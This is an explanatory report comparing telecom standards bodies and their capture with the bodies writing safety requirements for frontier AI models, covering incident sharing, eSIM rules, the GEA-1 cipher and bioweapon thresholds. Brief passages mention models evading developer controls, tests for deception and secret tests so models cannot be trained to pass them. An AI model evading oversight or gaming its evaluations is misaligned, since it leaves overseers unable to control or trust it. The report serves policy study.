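Incident data are records of cases in which a model caused harm, evaded its developer's controls or came close to doing either. A developer doesn't need a rival's permission to make its model safer, so nobody can use incident data to hold it up as a patent owner could. But without the rival's data, it may repeat a mistake the rival has already made. The company that reports an incident takes most of the risk, which may include bad publicity and lawsuits, while its competitors get much of the benefit. AI developers would therefore probably report too few incidents, whereas patent owners declare too many patents because each one might earn them money.

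The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to make reporting easier. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Six companies would otherwise need 15 agreements to cover every pair, so the shared agreement reduces negotiation, as a patent pool does.

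The resemblance is limited. Avanci pays owners to bring in their patents and has examiners check them. A developer instead receives the other members' reports in return for its own, and those members have no obvious way to tell what it has held back. The Forum could adopt ETSI's reciprocity condition and make access depend on contributions, but a company could satisfy that with trivial reports. Delrahim's letter also lists open access to a pool's licence among the measures that protect competition. A group of leading developers cannot easily offer open access to its reports, and it has a good reason not to when they describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. It could still give smaller developers a version without the dangerous details. Competition law would also limit what the members may discuss.

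Open specification licences suit material that is safe to publish. Under the Community Specification License, for example, contributors let anyone use the text of a specification, and the patents needed to implement it, without charge. Similarly, anyone may use software that members contribute to ETSI standards to check whether a product conforms, free of charge, even when the contributor wants FRAND terms for its use in the product itself. AI developers could use such licences to share test code, incident report formats and audit procedures. The licences would not oblige anyone to contribute secrets, and developers could combine them with a closed exchange for sensitive information.

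### Who pays for the research

ETSI's policy aims to reward patent owners "adequately and fairly", and the sums can be large. The English court calculated that one customer owed ZTE $392 million. A company that spends years on a better code can therefore hope to earn money from every phone that uses it, including its competitors' phones. This also gives companies a reason to push their own patented methods into the standard when another method would work as well.

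Safety testing has no obvious equivalent to patent royalties. A laboratory that invents a better test for deception can't count on a fee for each copy of a model, because the model works just as well for customers without the test. Developers might also prefer a test that their models pass more easily. A standard could require them to use the new test and pay a royalty, but the test's inventor would then have the same power as the owner of an essential patent. Grants from governments or charities avoid that problem. Membership fees would too, but they would make testers depend on the companies they test.

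Telecom companies don't rely on royalties for their conformance tests either. 3GPP's member companies lend it the experts who program the tests. Manufacturers have a reason to do so because they can't get their phones certified until the tests exist. AI developers would have the same reason to contribute staff only if their customers or governments refused models that had not passed the tests.

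## Have powerful members captured telecom standards, and what has restrained them?

A standards body or regulator is captured when some of the parties it should bind or serve control it at others' expense. Critics of telecom standards use the word for four complaints: a few large companies make most of the decisions, incumbents shut out a rival's technology, governments bend standards to their own ends, and nobody represents the public. The evidence for these complaints is uneven. A company can dominate a working group because it does most of the work, and that need not harm anyone. The clearest case of capture is the GSMA's eSIM standard, because operators controlled every stage of the process and used it to protect themselves from competition.

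### A few companies do most of the work

Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, used 3GPP's published meeting records to count who takes part. They collected attendance lists from 825 working group meetings between 2005 and 2014 and details of 301,316 written contributions from 2005 to 2013, and they counted subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. Of the 492 companies and other organisations that attended a meeting, nine submitted 60% of the contributions and 161 submitted none. The ten busiest companies wrote 47% of the documents in the group that sets service requirements, but 79% in one of the core network groups.

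The groups approved 27% of these documents and sent back another 24% for revision. Since a revised version counts as a new document, the approval rate understates how many ideas were eventually approved. The groups never discussed a further 15%, usually for lack of time. The chair decides which contributions a meeting will discuss, so companies have another reason to care who holds the post. The count gives a minor correction the same weight as a new radio technique. Two of the three authors worked for Qualcomm, one of the most active participants, but anyone can repeat the count from the public records.

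Counting subsidiaries together with their parent company shows more accurately who does the work, but it hides the extra votes that subsidiaries bring. The membership lists include Vodafone España, Vodafone Ireland and several other Vodafone companies separately. Even under the current cap, a large group can start with 16 of the 30 votes it needs to block a ballot of 100 votes, while a start-up has one. Keeping those votes requires sending people to meetings, which a large company can afford more easily.

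Large companies also hold most of the chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, identified the 20 organisations most active in 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. From 2014 to 2017, these organisations supplied 52% of the people at 3GPP meetings and 82% of the chairs and vice-chairs. The top five, Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, supplied 25% of attendees and 45% of chairs.

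These companies may simply employ the best-qualified people. The average chair had attended 113 meetings of 3GPP, against 57 for the average attendee, and had recently been an inventor on more than three times as many patent families. To separate the effect of the employer from that of the person's qualifications, the authors compared the people appointed to 110 posts with everyone who had attended the same group in the previous year. Their coefficients imply that an employee of a top-five company had about 3.6 times the odds of appointment of an employee of a company outside the top 20. After they accounted for experience and patents, the ratio fell to about 2.1, and the estimates behind it were no longer statistically significant.

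Baron and Kanevskaia conclude that people become chairs mainly because of their own expertise. Their data show that chairs are experts, but they don't show that employers are unimportant. The study covers only 110 appointments, so it could easily miss a real employer effect. Employers also pay for the travel that gives engineers their experience. In the fullest version of the analysis, a candidate's chances of becoming chair still rose with the number of colleagues their employer had sent to meetings. Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre where Baron worked.

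3GPP's rules limit what a company can do with a chairmanship. Members elect chairs by secret ballot for two-year terms. A chair and vice-chair can't come from the same region or corporate group unless nobody else is available, and neither can a chair and their successor. Chairs must act impartially, and 30% of a group can call for a vote on dismissing one. But every candidate needs a letter of support from an employer, which also pays the chair's salary.

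Defenders of the system argue that influence should follow investment. A column in PYMNTS (2024) describes the few companies that contribute technology as the research and development arm of the whole process, and Ericsson presents its approved contributions and chair positions as evidence of technical leadership. The argument has some force, because the 161 organisations that submitted nothing still got a standard they could build to, and a company with no say in the result would have less reason to contribute its best research. But it holds only if a good proposal from a smaller company can also succeed, and TruePosition sued because it believed its proposal had been blocked.

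### TruePosition's lawsuit

TruePosition, an American company, sold equipment that helped emergency services find callers. The equipment calculated a phone's position from the differences in when its signal reached each tower, so the phone needed no extra software. The company wanted this technique, known as U-TDOA, in the 4G standard. In July 2011 it sued Ericsson, Qualcomm, Alcatel-Lucent, ETSI and 3GPP in federal court in Philadelphia.

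TruePosition accused the three companies of conspiring to keep U-TDOA out of 3GPP's standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business for Their Members* (2013), it alleged that their employees had broken 3GPP's rules while chairing its committees. According to EE World Online's *Capital Currents Cell Phone Standards and Antitrust Behavior*, it also alleged that the companies had left U-TDOA out of Release 9 while promoting their own positioning technology, and had tried to rule out standalone equipment, the only kind that had worked in practice. Even a delay could have hurt TruePosition, because operators were already choosing equipment for their 4G networks.

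Judge Robert Kelly dismissed the complaint in January 2012. Courthouse News reports that he saw no "smoking-gun evidence" of an agreement. Companies may oppose the same proposal only because they have the same interests. The defendants argued that 3GPP was still working on the standard, so nobody could tell whether it would exclude U-TDOA. TruePosition filed a more detailed complaint in February, and in October Kelly allowed the case to proceed. He found the allegations "plausible when viewed in context and as a whole", according to the Benton Institute's *Three firms must defend mobile phone suit*. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that a conspiracy existed.

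The claim against 3GPP also survived. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell explains that 3GPP could be liable even if it knew nothing about the chairs' alleged misconduct. In 1982, the US Supreme Court similarly held an engineering society liable after volunteers used their committee positions to make a competitor's boiler safety device look dangerous. Such liability gives a standards body a financial reason to supervise its chairs. The defendants accused TruePosition of breach of contract, but Kelly found the terms of 3GPP's agreement too vague, according to Law360's *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company et al*.

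The case ended in settlements. In July 2014, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania permanently dismissed the claim against 3GPP (*TruePosition, Inc. vs. LM Ericsson Telephone Company, et al*, 2014). Later that month, Ericsson (2014) announced that TruePosition had withdrawn its allegations and received no payment from Ericsson. TruePosition said it had achieved its main aim, because 3GPP had finished adding U-TDOA to Release 11 in June.

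The settlements do not show whether the lawsuit ended an obstruction or whether 3GPP was slow and would have added the technology anyway. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, TruePosition did not get what it wanted through 3GPP's internal procedures because 3GPP's governing bodies had found nothing improper in the chairs' decisions.

### How operators wrote the eSIM rules

The eSIM makes it easier for customers to switch operators, so operators had a reason to limit what it could do. The GSMA began work on eSIMs in 2011 and wrote its own standard after a similar effort at ETSI stalled. The US Justice Department later investigated, and *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (Delrahim, 2019) describes its findings.

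A committee of operators decided what the standard had to achieve. Phone makers and others then worked out the technical design, and a meeting of all participants approved it by simple majority. Another committee of operators then had to approve the result. Phone makers could therefore propose designs and vote on them, but they could not adopt anything the operators opposed.

The standard required every compliant phone to let operators lock it to their networks. Users had to confirm each change of network, so a phone could not automatically switch to the cheapest operator or the strongest signal. The standard also allowed only one active subscription at a time. The department acknowledged that multiple subscriptions posed technical problems, but thought the ban would discourage companies from solving them. Internal emails made the operators' aims fairly clear. One GSMA executive told an operator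 that "we will always support members first". Another listed restrictions that phone makers had accepted and wrote that few of them would have passed in any other forum.

North American operators also wanted a more durable lock for phones sold in their region. After losing a vote among all participants, they tried to make the lock mandatory in North America through the GSMA's regional group, which had no phone makers. PTCRB tested phones against the eSIM standard and, until shortly before the letter, barred its operator members from distributing uncertified phones. Certification helps keep faulty phones off networks, but it also made the standard and the operators' restrictions hard for manufacturers to avoid.

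The US Department of Justice closed an inquiry into the GSMA and mobile carriers over eSIM standards in October 2016, according to MLex's *DOJ closes investigation of GSMA, mobile carriers over e-SIM standards* (2016). Competition Policy International's *US DOJ ends wireless carriers probe with no charges* reports that the department took up the issue again in 2018, while Apple and Google were pressing for more freedom to design phones with eSIMs. It ended the second inquiry without charges in November 2019. The GSMA said this showed that it had not broken antitrust law, according to TelecomTV's *GSMA too good at representing interests of telco members*.

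The GSMA nevertheless changed its procedures. Fierce Network's *GSMA revamps its eSIM standard to appease DoJ anti-collusion investigation* reports that the new procedures gave companies other than operators more say. The Justice Department expected the GSMA to use them to write a new eSIM standard. It said it did not intend to challenge the procedures but would watch how the GSMA applied them. The next major version of the standard, published in 2022, allowed several active subscriptions on one eSIM. The new procedures may have helped, although engineers also had time to solve the technical problems.

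The expertise defence is weak here, because knowing their networks doesn't qualify operators to decide how easily their customers should be able to leave. GSMA staff themselves described some of the provisions as "business benefits" for operators.

### A cipher weakened for export

Governments can influence a standard without controlling a committee. The GEA-1 cipher protected the data phones sent over GPRS, the data service of second-generation networks. A group of ETSI experts designed it in 1998 and kept the design secret. Its 64-bit key had about 18 billion billion possible values, but in 2021 Christof Beierle of Ruhr University Bochum and colleagues showed that an attacker needed to try only about 1.1 trillion (2^40).

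GEA-1 scrambles data with a stream of bits produced from three registers. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, so a key should be able to put them into 2^64 different states, but the way GEA-1 loads the key allows only 2^40. An attacker who knows a short piece of the stream can list the third register's possible outputs in a table of about 4.3 billion entries. The attacker then tries each possible state of the other two registers and looks in the table for an entry that completes the known stream.

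The researchers generated a million random ciphers of the same type, and none came close to being as weak as GEA-1, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The original design brief had also required the cipher to be exportable under the rules of the time. ETSI then told journalists that export controls had limited its strength. Operators and customers had relied for years on a cipher much weaker than its key length suggested. 3GPP banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers found it in several recent models, which certification had evidently not caught.

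By contrast, when China asked for a cipher of its own in 4G, the designers published it. Outside cryptographers found a weakness in an early version of the cipher, ZUC, and the designers corrected it before 3GPP added ZUC as an option in 2011. ZUC also served a government's industrial and security policy, but operators and researchers could examine its design.

### Does China control the committees?

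American officials worry that China could use leadership posts to shape standards. In 2019 Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that employees of Chinese companies might steer 3GPP and the ITU towards standards that favoured their employers. *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, by Pollock and Taylor, also argues that China seeks to dominate new technologies through such posts. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, thought policymakers had good reason to be wary of Chinese "strategic gamesmanship".

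Figures for 3GPP from Baron and Kanevskaia show that Chinese residents held fewer chairs than their attendance would suggest:

| Place of residence | Share of attendees, 2014–2017 | Share of chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34% | 59% |
| North America | 24% | 17% |
| China | 19% | 8% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% |

The table counts people by where they live, so a Huawei engineer in Sweden counts as European. Huawei's position was stronger than China's. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, reports that Huawei had more attendees than any other company at 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes Wi-Fi standards. Like other large companies, it held a disproportionate share of chair positions, and it had recruited more experienced participants than any competitor. The paper's records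 end around 2020, and Huawei may have gained more chair positions since then as its staff gained experience.

Headcounts don't show whether Chinese companies vote together, and 3GPP holds few formal votes, so direct evidence is scarce. The 2016 dispute over 5G codes provides some. Lenovo, a Chinese company, backed LDPC codes for large data blocks, against Huawei's polar codes. It supported polar codes in the next round, but Huawei still lost the contest for the data channel. In 2018, when Chinese internet users learned about Lenovo's first choice, many accused it of disloyalty, and its founder publicly defended the company. Chinese companies had not acted as a bloc, but the reaction made it riskier for one to break ranks in future.

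Chinese proposals may even face a disadvantage. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, cites a 2023 study by Schott and Schaefer, which found that international standards bodies have treated Chinese proposals with more scepticism. China's market may give it more influence than its votes do. In 2003 it planned to require its own wireless security standard, WAPI, in all Wi-Fi devices sold in the country. It dropped the general requirement after foreign governments and companies objected, although some government departments still have to use WAPI.

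In 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed that the ITU work on "New IP", a replacement for the protocol that carries data between networks. They argued that uses such as holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery times. Western governments and internet engineers feared that the plan would give states more control over traffic and move decisions about the internet's design from the IETF to the ITU, an intergovernmental body. The ITU did not adopt the proposal.

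Baron and Kanevskaia consider bodies with equal national votes especially vulnerable to lobbying and vote-packing. Some African and Asian countries turn ITU standards into regulation, so a standard that Western companies ignore can still have consequences there. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, reports that the ITU has been criticized for weak procedures and politically motivated proposals, and that these problems drove out several important participants, including some large American companies. Their departure leaves fewer engineers to object to bad proposals.

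The United States has interfered with standards work too. In 2019 it put Huawei, one of the most active companies in 3GPP, on a trade blacklist that restricted the sharing of technical information. For a while, this affected what engineers from many countries could discuss with Huawei. 3GPP responded with a statement on dealing with blacklisted companies, and for a short time chairs had to open meetings by declaring compliance with American export rules. 3GPP dropped the policy after its members objected.

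### Who speaks for phone users?

Galmar warns that AI governance modelled on 3GPP, with little input from civil society, could create new social problems. Attendance data support his description of 3GPP. In 2014–2017, companies employed 86% of the people at its meetings and 97% of its chairs. Much of the rest came from public research institutes, and almost nobody came from universities.

Consumer groups can join through a regional partner, and European law requires ETSI to encourage them to take part in its work. But each working group met six to eight times a year, on different continents. If every meeting lasted five days, following just one of the 13 groups would take a delegate 30 to 40 working days a year, not counting travel and reading, which a small charity could hardly spare.

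Users' interests sometimes reach the committees through regulators or companies. TruePosition had a market because American regulators required operators to locate emergency callers. In the eSIM dispute, a GSMA executive understood that one operator was worried about phone makers acting as "consumer champion". The phone makers wanted more flexible eSIMs for commercial reasons, but their customers' interests were the same. Government agencies have more direct access, including to the 3GPP group that specifies how networks let police intercept calls, while privacy campaigners have no comparable place.

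More civil society input would probably have made little difference to the choice between LDPC and polar codes. It might have helped with network locks, interception or a secret cipher, where users had an obvious stake. Galmar's example, phone addiction, is weaker because 3GPP's specifications mostly don't cover the apps that keep people looking at their phones.

### How well the safeguards worked

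| Safeguard | Where it helped | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Chinese companies could compete within 3GPP | Phone makers could join the eSIM work, but operators had the final say |
| Published contributions | Researchers could check claims of Chinese control | GEA-1's design and the GSMA's emails were secret |
| Supermajority votes | Neither camp could impose a single code on 5G | TruePosition needed support, not a way to block others |
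| Appeals | No clear success in these cases | 3GPP's governing bodies did not side with TruePosition |
| Antitrust law | The GSMA changed its eSIM procedures | Governments themselves had limited GEA-1's strength |
| Rival forums | The IETF offered an alternative to New IP | Phone makers had no realistic alternative for eSIMs |

A supermajority rule protects members who want to block a proposal, so it did little for a newcomer that wanted something added. It might have helped the phone makers, but the GSMA used simple majorities. Even then, the North American operators could turn to another committee when they lost. Rival forums can weaken fair decisions in this way, as well as let members escape unfair ones.

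Antitrust law was the most effective restraint on the operators, partly because investigators could obtain documents that no member would have published. It was also slow. TruePosition spent three years in court, and the Justice Department closed its first eSIM inquiry three years before the GSMA agreed to change its procedures. The weakness in GEA-1 became public after 23 years, and only because somebody gave researchers the secret design.

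## Who is writing common safety requirements for frontier models?

Several bodies are writing safety requirements for frontier models, but none of them has a position like 3GPP's. Three American developers plan a standards authority of their own. A new foundation, whose members range from OpenAI to Siemens, is writing criteria for checking AI products. International and European committees write formal standards, and the European Union has a code of practice that most of the large Western developers have signed. In December 2026 the bodies compared as follows:

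| Body | Who belongs | Who decides | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided | Undecided | Standards for tests, incident reports and audits | Unknown |
| Appia Foundation | 13 initial members | Its members | Open specifications for assessing AI | Only through contracts or laws that cite them |
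| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Its members | Issue briefs and technical reports | No |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | The same bodies, with one vote each | International standards | Only through contracts or laws that cite them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards bodies | The same bodies, with weighted votes | Standards for the EU's AI Act | No, but following them can serve as evidence of compliance |
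| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Independent experts wrote it and the European Commission approved it | One code in three chapters | No, but the AI Act binds those who don't sign |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers and answers to a federal agency. Developers would pay most of the costs, since the body would need expensive experts and computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis also told Axios that independent members should hold a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

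The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each, and a model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would voluntarily share it up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

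Hassabis wants the body to update the thresholds regularly as AI improves. He also told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and worse. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model as capable as the best of 2026 might no longer count as a frontier model in 2028, though it would be just as dangerous. The body could avoid this by tying some thresholds to dangerous abilities and not raising them.

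The White House considered a version of the plan. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The proposal then stalled, and the explanations come mostly from unnamed sources. TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* summarises a Politico report about an August phone call between President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. A White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his position, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Officials were also considering a weaker alternative, a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings.

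OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They said the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

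Li (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller Chinese summary of that report. According to the unnamed sources, the authority would:

- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

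The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources to do enough testing. The group also had not decided who could join. It was discussing candidates for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached some of them. By early December the three companies had not announced a launch.

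None of the three founders had originally asked for such a body. Hassabis wanted federal oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum under American leadership, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The comparison with FINRA is also weaker without a government agency overseeing the authority. It was already loose because, as TNW notes, FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, while the AI body's main task would be examining new models.

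### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. Most of the others are companies that build AI into their products or services, such as Ericsson, Siemens and Mastercard. Ericsson, one of 3GPP's most active members, is now helping to write AI specifications too because it wants a consistent way to show that AI in mobile infrastructure conforms to standards and regulations.

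International standards for AI often require an organisation to manage its risks without specifying what evidence would show that it has done so. Appia plans two layers of specifications to fill this gap without replacing existing standards. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer would state what an AI model, product or process has to do. The "Assessment Enablement" layer would help an assessor check whether it does, presumably with the test criteria and evaluation guidelines Appia has promised. 3GPP similarly separates its specifications from its tests.

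The specifications come in modules, so that each company is assessed only on what it controls. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company, which uses it to build a tool for screening loan applications and sells the tool to a bank. The developer would show that the model meets the relevant modules. The software company could reuse that evidence but would still have to show that its tool treats applicants fairly, and the bank would have to show that its staff use the tool properly. Without this reuse, every customer might ask the developer for a separate assessment. The GSMA's shared audits of network equipment spare vendors similar repetition.

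Reuse works only if the evidence still applies to the customer's product. A software company may give the model new instructions, connect it to other software or train it further, and any of these can change its behaviour. A test of the original model might then be poor evidence of how the loan tool behaves. Appia will need rules on which changes invalidate old evidence, as PTCRB has for phones.

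OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way for assessors in different countries to trust each other's results. OpenAI also lists what an assessment of a frontier model should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use and the elicitation methods. Requirements like these would make results easier to compare even if developers could not agree on a pass mark. But Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, talks mainly about systems that affect loans, schools and jobs. Its specifications may therefore be more useful for ordinary commercial AI than for reducing the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon.

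### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which also runs the 2025 incident-sharing agreement, is the existing body most similar to the planned authority. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. This keeps the discussions among people who know the technology, but it excludes most companies that buy models, as well as universities and consumer groups.

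The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports and has working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on companies' safety frameworks. Its papers can give developers a common vocabulary and a description of good practice, but members do not have to follow them, and the Forum does not certify anyone. According to Li, the founders of the new authority want a body with more power to carry out its standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that this would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

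### The international and European committees

Formal AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Countries belong through their national standards bodies and have one vote each, so a company has to work through its national delegation. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. OpenAI takes part in the committee's work, but it can't vote there as it could in an industry forum.

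An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received this certification. The standard requires a company to assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. It does not set the level of model capability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards, so two developers with very different limits could both be certified.

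The European Union relies on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The Commission asked the committee for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Experts from companies, universities and other organisations draft the text, and national standards bodies vote on it. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives companies a reason to follow even standards they dislike, although the standards are voluntary.

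JTC 21 missed its first deadline in 2025. Its work also mainly covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The European code of practice covers frontier models' cyber capabilities in more detail.

### The EU code of practice

The code, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose this risk, and the Commission can also designate others. Unlike Hassabis's benchmarks, this threshold does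 not rise automatically when the leading models improve.

A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, assess each covered model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The developer must consider four risks in particular: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. The chapter is probably the closest thing to a common safety requirement that frontier developers have accepted.

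Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to show in some other way that it does.

The code requires developers to define levels of risk for their models in measurable terms and to explain which levels they consider acceptable, but it leaves each developer to set those levels. Developers can therefore follow the same procedure and still disagree about whether the same model's risk is acceptable.

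### How far the companies' own rules agree

Most frontier developers already had safety frameworks when the EU published its code. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to assess their models and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

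METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers. METR is a non-profit group that tests frontier models. Some of its counts are:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable for the policy | 12 |
| How the company will update it | 12 |
| How often the company will test models | 9 |
| When it will halt a planned release | 9 |
| When it will halt development | 8 |
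| How it will elicit a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The policies of six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi) contain all six elements. A standards body could probably turn this common structure into a shared table of contents without much dispute. Developers agree less on the elements that would burden them most, such as the conditions for stopping work. Counting shared elements also can't show whether two policies define an element the same way.

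Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared company frameworks with established risk-management standards in 2025 and found that each could supply what the other lacked. The standards set out a full cycle in which an organisation identifies and estimates its risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces the rest and checks the results. Because they apply to almost any organisation, they contain little that is specific to frontier models. The company frameworks are much more specific about testing for dangerous capabilities, but they usually start from a short list of risks that the developer has chosen. A common text could take its procedure from the standards and its tests from the frameworks, but it would still need a threshold.

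### One threshold, five wordings

Nearly every developer worries that its model might help someone make a biological weapon. The table paraphrases how five of them described the threshold for this risk in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's and Google's thresholds also include other weapons of mass destruction.

| Developer | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
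| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (highest level) | Making possible an attack that could not happen without the model |
| xAI | Answering at least 1 in 20 restricted requests |

The first three developers are worried about much the same kind of model, though they would need to agree on what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" and how to measure expected harm. Meta and xAI measure different things. Suppose 5% of trained biologists could reproduce a known pathogen without AI and 10% could do so with a certain model. The model has doubled their chance of success, which OpenAI or Anthropic might well consider enough to meet their thresholds. It has not reached Meta's highest level, because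 some biologists could have succeeded without it. If its safeguards let through 3 of every 100 restricted requests, it stays within xAI's limit, however dangerous those three answers are.

xAI's limit is easy to check, and two laboratories using the same list of requests should get similar results. But it measures how well the safeguards work, not how dangerous the model would be without them. Meta's definition is closer to the harm people want to prevent, but it is hard to prove that an attack would be impossible without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on developers from a group that campaigns on AI risk, credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds but concluded that Meta would act too late. It also found that xAI did not explain what would happen when a model exceeded the company's limits.

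These companies have since published new or fuller versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. The companies had converged on having thresholds much faster than on what those thresholds should be.

### Who could capture these bodies?

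The planned authority has the most obvious risk of capture. If the reports are right, its founders would decide which models count as frontier models, write the requirements and choose the auditors. Mobile operators used similar control over the eSIM standard to limit competition. The authority's founders could do the same without breaking any rule, for example by requiring a large security team, which they already have and a smaller rival can't afford.

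Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. Cohere competes with them, so it has its own reasons to object. Axios expects a complicated certification process to be harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the three founders. Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies unless they build a very capable model.

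The problem is harder for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off dangerous customers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this reliably. Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. Such a requirement might exclude open-weight models even if it applied equally to every company. That could be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but the founders sell access to closed models and would profit from the rule.

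*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It recommends several levels of openness, depending on the results of a risk assessment. Open-weight developers would have good reason to help write such a standard, but Li reports that many of them, and Meta, were not expected to be part of the authority's first round of evaluations. They might later have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

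Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has its own safety framework, but it rejected the EU code and reportedly opposed a national regulator. Zuckerberg argued in August that delaying a model by even a month would weaken America's lead over China. If Meta stays outside the authority, the founders can agree more easily, but they could bind only themselves, and customers could still choose a capable model that had met none of their requirements.

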